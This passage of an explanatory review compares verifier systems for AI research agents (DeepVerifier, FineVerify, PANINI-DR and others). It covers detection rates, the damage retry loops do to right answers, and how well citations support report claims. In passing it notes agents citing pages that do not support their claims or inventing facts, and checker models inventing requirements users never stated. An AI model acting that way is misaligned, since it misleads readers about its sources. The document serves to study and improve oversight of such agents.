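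With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron reached an F1 of 0.96 on 2,586 human-labeled criteria, compared with 0.92 for the best competing system. On a smaller set of 860 criteria, Sanayei and colleagues removed parts of Sauron to see what each contributed. Removing the model call that rereads passages lowered F1 by 0.03 and the cost by about a third. Investigating each criterion separately lowered F1 by 0.01 and raised the cost by 63%, so sharing evidence saved money without making the verdicts worse. They did not test giving one verdict for a whole group of criteria, which would have been closer to DeepVerifier's single score.

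Sauron disagreed with the human labels on only 65 criteria, and all but three of the disagreements were about how to read the criterion rather than what the evidence showed. This is much better than the Qwen judge's result, but Sauron used a far stronger model and did not have to search the web. DeepVerifier could adopt the rereading step if its answering agent returned the relevant passage with each reply. This would catch some cases where the agent misread a page, but not those where it opened the wrong page or stopped reading too soon.

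## How many wrong answers does the check catch, and how many right ones does it reject?

In its main test, DeepVerifier rejected 71% of the wrong answers it checked and about 21% of the right ones. The second figure is calculated from the published rates. Wan and colleagues ran the test on GAIA-Web, the GAIA tasks that require web browsing, and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for both the research agent and the checker. Each GAIA task has a short reference answer, so it is clear whether a verdict was correct. This is often unclear when the checker judges a long report with many claims.

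### The full system and two cut-down versions

Wan and colleagues compared the full system with two versions that each lack one part. The no-search version has no answering agent, so the judge decides without looking anything up. The no-questions version has no question writer and therefore no list of error types. Its agent can still search the web but has no specific questions to answer.

| Version | Precision | Catch rate | Accuracy | F1 |
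|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 75.0% | 71.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% |
| No-questions | 87.0% | 47.6% | 72.2% | 61.5% |
| No-search | 100% | 14.3% | 60.0% | 25.0% |

The no-search version never rejected a right answer, but it caught only one wrong answer in seven. It was good at spotting obvious faults, such as a failed command, but tended to miss invented facts, overconfident claims and reliance on secondary sources, which can all be hard to detect without opening a page.

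The no-questions version caught nearly half of the wrong answers. Its high precision fits its tendency to solve the whole task again. A model that redoes a task often reaches the same answer again, so it accepts most answers, right or wrong.

Wan and colleagues report in their abstract that F1 improved by 12% to 48%. These figures are percentage points, for increases from 61.5 to 73.2 and from 25.0 to 73.2.

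### Rebuilding the counts

The test was small, which the reported percentages don't show. The counts below are calculated from those percentages.

The three catch rates are 5/7, 10/21 and 1/7, so the number of wrong answers has to be a multiple of 21. The no-questions version's precision, 86.96% before rounding, is 20/23. The smallest numbers that fit both facts are 20 catches out of 42 wrong answers, with 3 false alarms. If *R* is the number of right answers, the no-questions version gave 20 + (*R* − 3) correct verdicts on 42 + *R* answers. Setting that share equal to the reported 72.2% gives *R* = 48, for a total of 90 answers. Multiples of 90 would fit too, but the GAIA-Web scores elsewhere in the paper are also whole ninetieths. (These are not the 90 tasks behind the list of error types.)

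| Version | Wrong answers rejected (of 42) | Right answers rejected (of 48) | Correct verdicts (of 90) | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 30 | 10 | 68 | 38 of 50 (76%) |
| No-questions | 20 | 3 | 65 | 45 of 67 (67%) |
| No-search | 6 | 0 | 54 | 48 of 84 (57%) |
| No check at all | 0 | 0 | 48 | 48 of 90 (53%) |

The last column matters most to someone who wants to use the answers. Without a check, 53% of the answers are right. The full system raises this to 76% of the answers it accepts, a gain of 23 points that some researchers call the verifier gain. But almost one in four accepted answers is still wrong, and the system rejects 40 answers, ten of which are right.

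### How much could be luck?

The full system was accurate on 68 answers and the no-questions version on 65, a difference too small to support a ranking. When Pavlíček and colleagues reran their much smaller judge on identical input, it changed about 7% of its verdicts. At that rate, about six verdicts out of 90 would change.

Both rates are also uncertain. The check caught 30 of 42 wrong answers, which gives a 95% interval (the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well) of about 56% to 83%. It rejected 10 of 48 right answers, which gives an interval of about 12% to 34%. A second test of the same system could easily find that it catches 60% of errors and rejects 30% of right answers, which would make it much less attractive to most people.

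The evidence that search helps is much stronger. The full system caught 30 errors and the version without search caught six. That gap is too large to attribute to chance, regardless of how many errors both caught.

On the set questions, the full system caught 30 errors and the other version caught 20. How likely luck is to produce such a gap depends on how many errors both versions caught. If the full system caught the same 20 errors plus ten more, luck would produce a gap this large in about one test in 500. If the two versions had only eight catches in common, the fewest the totals allow, it would do so in about one test in eight.

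A checker can also catch more errors by rejecting more answers. The full system rejected 40 answers, 17 more than the 23 rejected by the no-questions version. Of the 67 answers that the no-questions version accepted, 22 were wrong, so rejecting another 17 of them at random would have caught five or six more errors. The full system caught ten more. This suggests that the questions help the checker tell right answers from wrong ones, as well as making it stricter. A better comparison would adjust each version's cut-off on the judge's four-point scale until all versions rejected the same number of right answers, but the published results use a single cut-off.

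### When most answers are right

Nearly half of the answers in this test were wrong, which makes a strict checker look better than it would if errors were rarer. The next table shows what would happen with 10,000 answers, 1,000 of them wrong, if each version caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates as in this test.

| Version | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Rejections that are justified | Correct verdicts |
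|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 714 | 1,875 | 28% | 78% |
| No-questions | 476 | 563 | 46% | 89% |
| No-search | 143 | 0 | 100% | 91% |
| No check at all | 0 | 0 | n/a | 90% |

Only about 28% of the answers the full system rejects would now be wrong. The accuracy ranking would also reverse, and the full system would do worse than having no checker. The no-questions version becomes more accurate than the full system when the share of wrong answers falls to about 38%, not far below the 47% in the test.

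The no-search version's top ranking is uncertain. It raised no false alarms on 48 right answers, but its true false-alarm rate could still be around 6%, which would mean more than 500 false alarms here.

Accuracy also counts false alarms and missed errors equally, though they are rarely equally bad. Compared with the no-questions version, the full system would catch 238 more errors in this example and raise about 1,310 more false alarms, or between five and six for each extra error caught. The full system is still the better choice if someone spends ten minutes looking at sources after each false alarm and loses a day to each missed error, but probably not if rejected answers are just discarded.

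The rates would probably also change with a better research agent. It would make fewer obvious mistakes, so its remaining errors might be harder to catch. But its record might also contain fewer slips for the question writer to ask about, which would lower the number of false alarms.

### Sending rejected answers back

So far the checker has only sorted answers. Wan and colleagues also used its verdicts to make the research agent try again.

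When the judge rejects an answer, a model gets a further prompt for advice, containing the task, the rejected answer, the summary of the record and the replies to the follow-up questions. It writes a brief reflection and up to three instructions, which can name sources to open or actions to take. It may also suggest the answer itself. In the invented case of Marta Velling, the advice might be to open the CV on her department's website and look for anything older than 1998. The research agent then attempts the task again and the checker examines the new answer. This repeats until the judge accepts an answer, for up to ten rounds.

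The prompt for this step describes the rejected answer as wrong, without mentioning that the judge might have made a mistake, and warns the model that "you will be punished" if the agent fails again. It also states that the agent will strictly follow the model's instructions. So when the judge has rejected a right answer, the model has to explain an error that doesn't exist and direct the agent somewhere else.

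### Accuracy by round

The table gives the share of tasks with a right answer at the start and after two, four and ten rounds.

| Test | Model | Start | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, web tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51.1% | 58.9% | 63.3% | 62.2% |
| GAIA, other tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6% | 53.6% | 56.2% | 54.9% |
| GAIA, all tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.2% | 56.5% | 60.1% | 58.9% |
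| GAIA, all tasks | GPT-4.1 | 29.5% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| XBench-DeepSearch | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 47% | 45% | 44% |
| BrowseComp | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 10% | 9% | 9% |

Every row ends higher than it started, and the largest gain is on the web tasks, where the number of right answers rose from 46 to 56 out of 90. (The agent started with 46 right answers here and 48 in the detection test, so the two experiments probably used different runs.)

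Almost all of Claude's gain on GAIA came from the web tasks. On the other tasks, such as those involving files or reasoning, accuracy was only 1.35 points higher after ten rounds. There seem to be about 75 of these tasks, so the gain amounts to one more correct answer. Wan and colleagues take this gain as a sign that the feedback works beyond web research, but one task is hardly evidence of that. A small gain is to be expected, since the checker asks about sources.

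With GPT-4.1, the gain over all of GAIA was 2.4 points. This gain may have been smaller because GPT-4.1 is worse at detecting errors, worse at giving advice or less able to act on it. It is hard to know which, because the published detection rates are for Claude only.

Wan and colleagues report accuracy gains of 8% to 11% on "challenging subsets" of GAIA and XBench in their abstract, including in the version published in July 2026. The GAIA results fit that range, but the gain on XBench-DeepSearch was 6 points in the best round and 3 points at the end.

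Accuracy peaked early on all three tests. With Claude, it was highest at round 4 on GAIA and at round 2 on the other two. Users have no answer key, so they can't pick the best round afterwards, and the peak figures overstate the accuracy they would get. But they could set a limit much lower than ten rounds in advance. Stopping at round 4 would have matched or beaten ten rounds in every row of the table, and each round skipped saves a full run of the research agent on every task still in the loop.

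### Why the gains stop

Each round can correct a wrong answer or make a right one wrong. Wan and colleagues found that corrections were more common at first but quickly became rarer, while new errors were less common but persisted from round to round. Accuracy stops rising when the two are equally common.

Repairs dwindle because the tasks that need only a pointer to a better page get fixed in the first few rounds and leave the loop. The remaining tasks are ones the agent can't solve even with advice. Damage can continue because newly repaired answers also have to pass the check. If the false-alarm rate from the detection test applies, the judge rejects about one in five of these right answers, and the agent may then replace them with wrong ones.

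On XBench, accuracy fell from 47% after round 2 to 41% after round 3. The whole-number percentages suggest a set of 100 tasks, so the loop lost at least six right answers in a single round. The judge must have rejected all six, because accepted answers can't change. At the GAIA-Web rates, about 40 of the 47 right answers would already have left the loop, and the judge would have rejected only one or two of the rest. Either false alarms were much more common on this Chinese-language test, or the tasks still in the loop were ones on which the judge tends to reject right answers. The final gain of three points is smaller than the six-point drop between those two rounds.

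### Missed errors are final

The loop stops when the judge accepts an answer, so any wrong answer it accepts is never checked again. The agent started the GAIA-Web retry test with 44 wrong answers. If the judge caught 71% of them at the first check, it accepted about 13. Even if the agent then got every other task right, it could reach only about 77 right answers out of 90.

The actual result was 56, so errors missed at the first check can't be the main limit. Of the 34 answers that were wrong at the end, about 21 came from tasks whose first answer the judge had rejected, in a few cases wrongly. Up to ten more attempts at each of these tasks still didn't lead to a right final answer.

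Each extra round of checking also gives the agent another chance to get a wrong answer accepted. If the agent gets a task wrong every time, and each check independently catches the error with a probability of 5/7, the chance that the judge rejects ten answers in a row is (5/7)¹⁰, or about 3%. In the other 97% of cases, the judge accepts a wrong answer within ten rounds and the loop ends. Real checks aren't independent, since a judge that spots a bad source once will probably spot it again. The chance of accepting a wrong answer should therefore be lower than 97%, but it still rises with more rounds.

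An acceptance in a late round is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than an acceptance at the first check. In the detection test, 76% of accepted answers were right. If the judge had accepted nearly every answer by round 10 of the GAIA-Web retry test, only about 62% of accepted answers would have been right, because that was the accuracy over all tasks. A user who sees only "accepted" can't tell an early acceptance from a late one, so the system should at least display how many attempts the answer took.

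### When is a retry worth it?

Retrying rejected tasks can replace right answers with wrong ones, so it helps only if the agent's success rate on the retries is higher than the share of rejected answers that were already right. The detection results give that share, which is 1 minus the checker's precision.

On GAIA-Web, precision was 75%, meaning 25% of the rejected answers were right, so retrying would raise accuracy only if the agent succeeded on more than 25% of the rejected tasks. If the rates from the detection test held, the judge rejected about 41 answers at the first check, about 10 of which were right, and by round 10 the agent had right answers on about 20 of those tasks, well above 25%.

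Retrying is even safer on BrowseComp, because only 5% of the agent's initial answers were right, so almost any rejection would be justified. At the GAIA-Web rates, out of 100 answers, the judge would reject about 68 of the 95 wrong ones and one of the five right ones. The agent would then need to solve just over 1% of the rejected tasks to break even. Accuracy after round 2 stayed at 9% or 10%, but the agent could solve hardly any of the tasks, with or without advice.

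For an agent that is right 90% of the time, precision would be about 28%. Retrying would then raise accuracy only if the agent succeeded on more than 72% of the rejected tasks. If it succeeded on only half, as on GAIA-Web, accuracy would fall from 90% to about 84%. A better agent would probably find its right answers again more often than that, especially if the advice were worded with less certainty that they were wrong. Still, adding a retry loop to a good agent without measuring false alarms could easily make it worse.

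Some of the ten-task gain on GAIA-Web may come from the extra attempts rather than the advice. An agent that retried the rejected tasks without reflection or instructions would also get some of them right, because its answers vary from run to run. The published tables don't include a run of the loop without the advice, so we can't tell how much the advice helps.

### Counting repairs and damage in full

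A method can achieve a net gain by correcting a few wrong answers without making any right ones wrong, or by correcting many while making a smaller but still large number of right ones wrong. *BiVerify* (2026), a paper on self-correction in mathematics, gives both counts for three methods that started from the same 1,190 solutions, 543 right and 647 wrong.

| Method | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged | Net gain |
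|---|---|---|---|
| ProgCo | 61 (9.4%) | 20 (3.7%) | 41 |
| ProgCo-Py | 79 (12.2%) | 23 (4.2%) | 56 |
| BiVerify | 261 (40.3%) | 22 (4.1%) | 239 |

All three methods turned about the same number of right answers wrong, and BiVerify did best because it corrected far more wrong ones. ProgCo's new errors cancelled out a third of its corrections, while BiVerify's cancelled out about 8%. These rates don't carry over to source checking, because a mathematical solution contains what one needs to check it, while a web answer depends on finding the right page. But the table shows why corrections and new errors should be counted separately for any retry method. For DeepVerifier on GAIA-Web, a net gain of ten answers could mean 12 corrections and two new errors, or 25 and 15. The second would be much more worrying for anyone whose agent is already good.

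### Keeping the earlier answers

Damage happens because a new answer replaces the old one. A system that keeps all its candidates can avoid much of it.

Zeng and colleagues used this approach in their "Heavy" agents, which make several attempts at a question and use a checker to choose among the answers. A right answer with a low score can still be chosen if the others score lower. Their GLM-4.5 Heavy reached 54% on BrowseComp, 66% on GAIA and 68% on XBench-DeepSearch. These scores are far above DeepVerifier's, but the underlying model is different, so the comparison doesn't show which way of using a checker is better.

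Zeng and colleagues also tried making a single run longer, for example with budget forcing, which pushes a model to continue when it would otherwise stop. This improved results at first and then made them worse. DeepVerifier's results showed a similar early peak, but no checker was rejecting right answers in these longer runs, so false alarms may not fully explain that peak. Agents may also just do worse when repeatedly told to continue.

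*Marco DeepResearch* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that addresses both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers. Its 8-billion-parameter agent also acts as its own checker. It checks each candidate answer separately and can keep looking for others until it has used 600 tool calls. At the end, it compares all the candidates and gives a final answer, so it can still choose a right answer that failed its first check or reject a wrong one that passed. When a run goes badly, the system deletes everything except the original question and basic instructions, and the agent starts again. This keeps earlier mistakes from influencing later attempts, but it also discards anything useful the agent had found.

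Zhu and colleagues report that their agent beats others of its size on most of the hardest tests, including BrowseComp, and matches or exceeds several agents with 30 billion parameters. They also changed the training questions and the example runs the agent learned from, so the final scores don't measure the effect of the check alone.

They also use retries in training, but there they know from reference answers which runs failed. They send only those runs back, with a checker's diagnosis, and keep the new runs that reach the right answer. False alarms can't do any damage here, because no right answer goes back for another attempt.

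### Training a small model to check

Open models often gain little from this kind of feedback, so Wan and colleagues used DeepVerifier to create training data for one. They collected 400 answers from the Claude-based agent on WebAggregatorQA tasks, had DeepVerifier check them, and kept only the checks that reached the correct verdict. After balancing acceptances and rejections, they had 4,646 examples. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on these examples and the existing training data for Cognitive Kernel-Pro.

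The resulting model, DeepVerifier-8B, went from 26.7% to 32.2% on GAIA over ten rounds, a gain of 5.5 points. A model trained only on the Cognitive Kernel-Pro data gained 2.6 points, and the original Qwen3-8B gained almost nothing. The gap between the two trained models is encouraging but small, about five tasks. These scores are for the agent and checker working together, so they don't measure how many errors DeepVerifier-8B catches or how many right answers it rejects.

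### Newer models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 both date from the first half of 2025, and much stronger models have been released since. The detection rates are therefore a poor guide to how well a checker built today would do. A newer answering agent should be better at finding the right page, and a newer judge should be better at reading the replies.

Research agents have also improved, which makes the checker's precision harder to maintain. GLM-4.5 Heavy scored 66% on GAIA, and at that accuracy DeepVerifier's old rates would give a precision of about 64%, down from 75%. To restore 75% precision while still catching the same share of errors, the checker could reject only about 12% of right answers, instead of 21%. For an agent that is right 90% of the time, it would have to reject under 3%.

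## Would questions drawn from the task itself work better?

DeepVerifier's question writer looks for weak points in the agent's record, so its questions depend on what the agent did. The alternative is to list the conditions in the user's question before looking at any answer, and test every candidate answer against that list. *FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that works this way.

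### From one question to a list of conditions

FineVerify uses the same model as a proposer, which searches for an answer, and a verifier, which checks it. The verifier first splits the user's question into short statements, each with one condition. For a question about a three-author paper published before June 2023, two of the statements would be "X was published before June 2023" and "X has three authors". The prompt includes instructions not to answer the question or add new conditions.

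For each candidate answer, the verifier then searches for evidence on every statement and chooses one of three labels:

- **Supported:** a source explicitly confirms the statement for this candidate.
- **Contradicted:** a source explicitly refutes it.
- **Not found:** the evidence does neither clearly. This includes weak, indirect and ambiguous evidence.

The first two labels require a quotation from the source. The verifier's context is only partly separate from the proposer's. It never includes the proposer's record, but it does include the candidate answer and the proposer's explanation, which the verifier may use to choose search terms but not as evidence.

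The score is the share of statements that are supported:

score = supported statements / all statements

"Not found" and "contradicted" both count as zero. In the main test, the proposer makes up to four attempts. If a candidate scores 1, FineVerify stops and returns it. Otherwise it returns the highest-scoring candidate, choosing the earliest if there is a tie. If the proposer repeats an answer, FineVerify reuses the saved labels instead of checking it again.

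### An example with two candidates

In an invented example, a user asks for a dam that opened in the 1960s, stands on a river that crosses a national border, had a woman as its chief designer, and suffered spillway damage in a 2011 flood. The proposer's first attempt returns Orlesk Dam and its second returns Tavna Dam.

| Condition | Orlesk Dam | Tavna Dam |
|---|---|---|
| Opened in the 1960s | Supported | Supported |
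| River crosses a national border | Supported | Supported |
| Chief designer was a woman | Not found | Supported |
| Spillway damage in a 2011 flood | Not found | Not found |
| Score | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Tavna is the right answer, but the search missed the only report of the flood damage, a scanned document. Neither dam scores 1, so the proposer tries twice more and returns Orlesk both times. A majority vote would now choose Orlesk by three to one, but FineVerify reuses Orlesk's saved score and returns Tavna.

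If the verifier had found a page naming a man as Orlesk's designer, that label would have changed to "contradicted", but the score would still be 0.50.

### How much does it help?

Zhao and colleagues tested FineVerify on 564 questions from four sets. Two hundred came from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp in which agents search a fixed collection of documents, and the rest required live web search. The table compares FineVerify with simpler ways of using four attempts.

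| Method | GPT-5-mini | Gemini-3-flash |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.2% | 71.3% |
| Most common answer | 60.1% | 73.1% |
| Answer with one overall check score | 64.7% | 75.2% |
| Answer the agent was most confident in | 65.8% | 75.5% |
| New answer written from all four | 66.3% | 76.8% |
| FineVerify | 67.4% | 76.9% |

FineVerify beat a single attempt by 8.2 points with GPT-5-mini and 5.6 with Gemini-3-flash, but most of this gain comes from having four attempts to choose from. GPT-5-mini got 334 questions right with one attempt and 380 with FineVerify. Choosing the answer in which the agent had expressed the most confidence, with no checking, got 371 right. With Gemini-3-flash, FineVerify got one more question right than writing a new answer from all four attempts.

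The best test of splitting the question is the comparison with the row for one overall check score. That method, adapted from Zeng and colleagues, also searches for evidence on each candidate, but the model gives the whole answer one score. Splitting the question got 15 more questions right with GPT-5-mini and 10 more with Gemini-3-flash. It also cost less, at $0.45 per question compared with $0.59 with GPT-5-mini, partly because of early stopping. Four attempts with no check cost $0.41.

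FineVerify's advantage grows with more attempts. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 67.5% with 12, which was better than the larger GPT-5, and to 70.0% with 16. Majority voting barely improved with more attempts, because the right answer is often rare among the candidates. Zeng and colleagues saw the same problem on BrowseComp with the open model K2. At least one of 16 attempts was right on about 34% of questions, but the most common answer was right on only about 12%.

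### What should "not found" count for?

When Zhao and colleagues counted "not found" as support, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, close to the 49.5% it gets with a single attempt. Sources rarely state that something didn't happen, such as that Orlesk's spillway wasn't damaged in 2011. In a small sample of wrong answers from GPT-5-mini, the verifier labeled 31 of 60 statements "not found" and only three "contradicted". If "not found" counts as support, many wrong answers get a full score, and FineVerify stops at the first answer that does. In the dam example, it would have returned Orlesk without considering Tavna.

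Giving "not found" half a point instead of zero made almost no difference. Accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus was 61.0%, which was one question better, and accuracy on another set was one question worse.

The verifier can also return "not found" for a right answer. One question depended on which OECD countries had the most mammography machines per person in 2023. The right answer was Finland, but the OECD's page shows 2022 figures until the reader changes the year with an on-screen control. The verifier could not operate the control, so it found no support for Finland. This does little harm if the other candidate answers lose points in the same way, but it matters a great deal if there is only one answer to accept or reject.

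### Choosing an answer is not the same as rejecting one

FineVerify always returns an answer, even if every candidate is wrong. The published percentages imply that at least one of GPT-5-mini's four attempts was right on 419 of the 564 questions. On the other 145, FineVerify was certain to return a wrong answer. Its accuracy doesn't show whether those answers got scores low enough for the user to be warned.

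Zhao and colleagues also report that FineVerify chose a right answer in 90.7% of the cases where one was available. Many of those cases were easy because most or all of the candidates were right. A single attempt got 334 questions right, so picking a candidate at random would have succeeded in about 80% of the same cases.

A checker only has to rank answers to choose between them, but to reject a single answer it needs a cut-off score that works across questions. Such a cut-off is hard to set because, in the small sample, sources supported 43% of the statements about GPT-5-mini's wrong answers but 81% of those about Gemini-3-flash's. With a cut-off of 0.75, the checker would probably accept many of Gemini-3-flash's wrong answers.

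Requiring a full score would be safer but would reject many right answers. Three of the 58 statements about GPT-5-mini's right answers came back "not found", and human reviewers judged that all three should have been "supported". BrowseComp-Plus questions have about 13 conditions each, so if each check wrongly fails at that rate, independently of the others, about half of all right answers would miss a full score.

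One solution is to let the checker withhold a verdict, which DeepVerifier's four-point scale doesn't allow. *FinVerify* (2026), which is unrelated to FineVerify, describes a checker for financial answers that can accept, reject or abstain. The table shows its results on 357 answers. The split of abstentions between right and wrong answers is calculated from the published totals.

| | Rejected | Abstained | Accepted | Total |
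|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 135 | 34 | 21 | 190 |
| Right answers | 65 | 33 | 69 | 167 |

The checker caught 71% of the wrong answers and raised false alarms on 39% of the right ones. Treating every abstention as a rejection raises the catch rate to 89%, but it also raises the false alarm rate to 59%. A user who can check the 67 abstentions by hand doesn't have to make that trade-off.

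Abstaining can also make the remaining verdicts more reliable. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a checker for agents that operate computers. On one test of phone tasks, the checker gave a verdict on 82% of runs and was right on 95% of those. Counting the undecided runs as failures lowered its accuracy to 90.5%.

### Ruling out other answers

Even a full score doesn't prove that an answer is the only one that fits. Zhao and colleagues discovered this when they used FineVerify to check BrowseComp-Plus itself for mistakes, looking for official answers that failed a condition and questions on which several answers got a full score. Two of them reviewed each case and confirmed errors in 10 of the 200 questions.

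Four of the ten questions contained a false or unsupported condition. One treated an article's author and the winner of an architecture medal as the same person, when they only shared a name. The other six had more than one acceptable answer, although in three of these the answers were only different forms of one name. In a more serious case, the question asked for a book about a drug made from a flower, and two books on opium by Barbara Hodgson matched every clue.

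Zhao and colleagues corrected these errors before the main test. Because the corrections could have favored their method, they ran a second test on 150 uncorrected questions. FineVerify got 64.0% right, compared with 53.3% for a single attempt, but it got only one more question right than the method with one overall check score.

With early stopping, FineVerify would return whichever of Hodgson's books came up first. *PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system with a stricter rule. The system splits a task into smaller questions and checks each finding before using it in later steps. A finding passes only if the evidence supports it and distinguishes it from plausible alternatives.

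In one of their examples, the question is how old the US president's wife was when the Camp David Accords were signed. The system first has to identify the president at the time, Jimmy Carter. A page showing that Ronald Reagan was a president would not be enough, because the evidence has to show who was in office on the day of signing. In another run, the system had to find the editor of a short film and proposed only a surname, "Georgopoulos". The checker rejected it as ambiguous, and the researcher then found credits with the full name.

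In the invented case of Marta Velling, the journal's page shows that she wrote the 1998 paper but doesn't rule out an earlier one, so the agent's answer should fail the second part of the test. But PANINI-DR's checker doesn't search for alternatives itself. If no one has found the 1994 conference paper, the checker might accept the list on the profile site as proof that nothing earlier exists.

It is unclear how much the second part of the rule contributes. On 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions, PANINI-DR got 73.3% right with its checks and 57.3% without them. But the version without checks lacked both parts of the rule and other checks on citations. It also did less research, using fewer than half as many input tokens on the median question. More checking wasn't always better. When Turali and colleagues raised the limit on retries after a failed check from five to ten, accuracy fell to 66.0%.

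Marco DeepResearch, the small agent that acts as its own checker, includes a search for alternative answers, but only when its developers write training questions. One model looks for other answers that fit all the clues, and another adds clues until the first finds none or ten rounds have passed. When the trained agent answers a real question, it considers no alternatives beyond the candidates it has already found.

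Zhu and colleagues measured how much this checking improved accuracy beyond restarting the agent when a run went badly. On 200 BrowseComp questions, restarts alone raised accuracy from 17.3% to 23.7%, and adding the checks raised it to 32.3%. On GAIA, restarts added almost nothing, while the checks added 8.4 points. Some of the gain may come from extra candidates, because the agent can continue searching after each check.

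### What each kind of question can miss

The two sources of questions tend to miss different faults. The table compares them for a checker that uses only one source.

| Fault | Questions from the record | Questions from the task |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ignored a condition | Easy to miss, because no step in the record deals with it | Tested directly, if the list includes the condition |
| The agent trusted an incomplete or unreliable page | Tested directly, if the question writer suspects the page | Easy to miss, if the checker trusts the same page |
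| The answer is right but the citation is wrong | Can be caught | Missed, because no question concerns the citation |

Suppose an agent returns Orlesk Dam without considering the 2011 flood. Its record might contain only good pages about the dam's age and location, with nothing suspicious for a question writer to flag. DeepVerifier's question writer is also given the task, so it might notice the gap, but it isn't required to go through the conditions one by one. FineVerify goes through each condition for every answer.

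Velling's case is harder for questions drawn from the task. They would ask whether she wrote the 1998 paper, which she did, and whether it is her earliest, which repeats the original problem. For rankings, counts and comparisons, FineVerify's prompt for web questions tells the model to prefer one statement about the final result. The verifier might then find the same profile page as the agent and label the statement "supported". Access to the record would at least show a question writer that the answer depends on that page.

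Splitting is also less useful when a question has few conditions. On the three sets that used live web search, FineVerify produced only three or four statements per question.

The list itself can be wrong, though this seems rare. Human reviewers checked 60 of FineVerify's lists and found one mistake. The original question mentioned an author "nominated twice for a writing award", and the model turned this into nominations for two different awards. PANINI-DR's plan for the short film left out a clue about the plot, so the final check never tested it.

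Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, combine the two approaches for agents that carry out tasks on websites, such as shopping. They write the criteria from the task alone, because a model that writes and scores criteria in a single step tends to fit them to what the agent did. They also found that models invent requirements the user never stated. No list drawn from the task can cover everything an agent might do wrong, such as buying an unwanted warranty, so they add a separate step that searches the record for unrequested actions.

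In two tests against human labels, this checker accepted 1% and 8% of failed runs, but it rejected 32% and 31% of successful ones. Unlike FineVerify's figures, these measure how often the checker rejects single results, but the tasks involve actions on websites rather than claims about sources.

None of these studies tested both kinds of question on the same answers. Zhao and colleagues compared FineVerify with five other methods and Turali and colleagues compared PANINI-DR with seven, but neither group included DeepVerifier. DeepVerifier and FineVerify were both tested on GAIA, but with different models and different selections of questions. DeepVerifier also sent rejected answers back with advice, while FineVerify chose among separate attempts. A fair test would give both question writers the same answers, answering agent and search budget, and count the errors caught and the false alarms.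 It should also include a checker that draws questions from both sources. That checker would need more than DeepVerifier's three questions to cover the 13 or so conditions in a typical BrowseComp-Plus question.

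## Does the method work on long reports with many citations?

DeepVerifier and FineVerify each check one short answer, but deep research agents usually return a report. Most long reports contain some mistakes, so a single verdict on the whole report is of little use to a reader, and the checker has to judge each claim separately.

DeepVerifier's three questions would cover only a small part of a report with many claims. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearchEval*, collected 900 reports from nine commercial systems and counted the statements that a web search could check, such as those with numbers, dates or names. The average per report ranged from 25 to 87, depending on the system. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, found that a single report can contain hundreds of checkable statements and that one difficult claim can take hours to check.

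### Choosing claims and reading them in context

Huang and colleagues sample claims by importance and risk. They rate importance from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (the main argument fails without it). In their example, 40% of the sample comes from the top level, 35% from the next and none from the lowest. Within each level, a claim is more likely to be drawn if an AI agent has already marked it as doubtful.

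This directs effort to the claims that matter most, but the sample will contain relatively few of the errors that fool AI agents. The sample will also probably have a higher share of bad claims than the whole report.

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge choose which claims to check. The system scores reports and compares them in pairs, and it checks a claim only if the result could affect its judgment. It opens the cited page first, then searches further if needed. The system agreed with human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs of reports, but this agreement doesn't measure how many false claims it caught.

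A checker also needs the text around each claim. A sentence that begins "In that study" can't be checked alone, so Huang and colleagues' checker reads the whole report first. It therefore has no separate context, because it sees the argument that the claim belongs to.

They label each sentence "supported" if every part of it is supported, "contradictory" if any detail is contradicted, and "inconclusive" if a detail lacks enough evidence. For scoring, they count the last two as unsupported.

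### Does the page support the claim, or is the claim true?

A checker can compare a claim with the page it cites or with everything it can find on the subject. Checking the cited page takes less work, but it skips claims without a citation and accepts any claim that faithfully repeats a bad source. A wider search can catch errors in both kinds of claim, but it may accept a true claim whose citation is wrong.

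Checking a claim against a single study and checking it against a wider search can give opposite verdicts. SciFact, a test of scientific claims, includes the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. Its answer key marks the claim as supported because a study found no convincing link for the gene's common variants. But clinical geneticists treat CHEK2 as a gene that can raise the risk, mainly because of rare variants. Huang and colleagues' checker searched more widely and rejected the claim.

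Cited pages often fail to support the claims attached to them. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of citations led to a page on the right topic. But a judge model found that the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. Some of these failures may come from the study's software, which applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the citation was not meant to cover.

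The share of claims supported by their cited pages also fell as the agents searched more. For GPT-5.4, it fell from 79% with a limit of two tool calls to 17% with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The rates for working links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout, so a checker that tested only those would have missed the decline.

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou et al., 2026) found similar rates in company research reports from four commercial agents. Depending on the agent, the cited sources supported 53% to 86% of claims and did not contain 11% to 34%. The remaining 3% to 13% had links that were too general, changeable or inaccessible to check. All four agents did worse on claims with numbers than on other claims.

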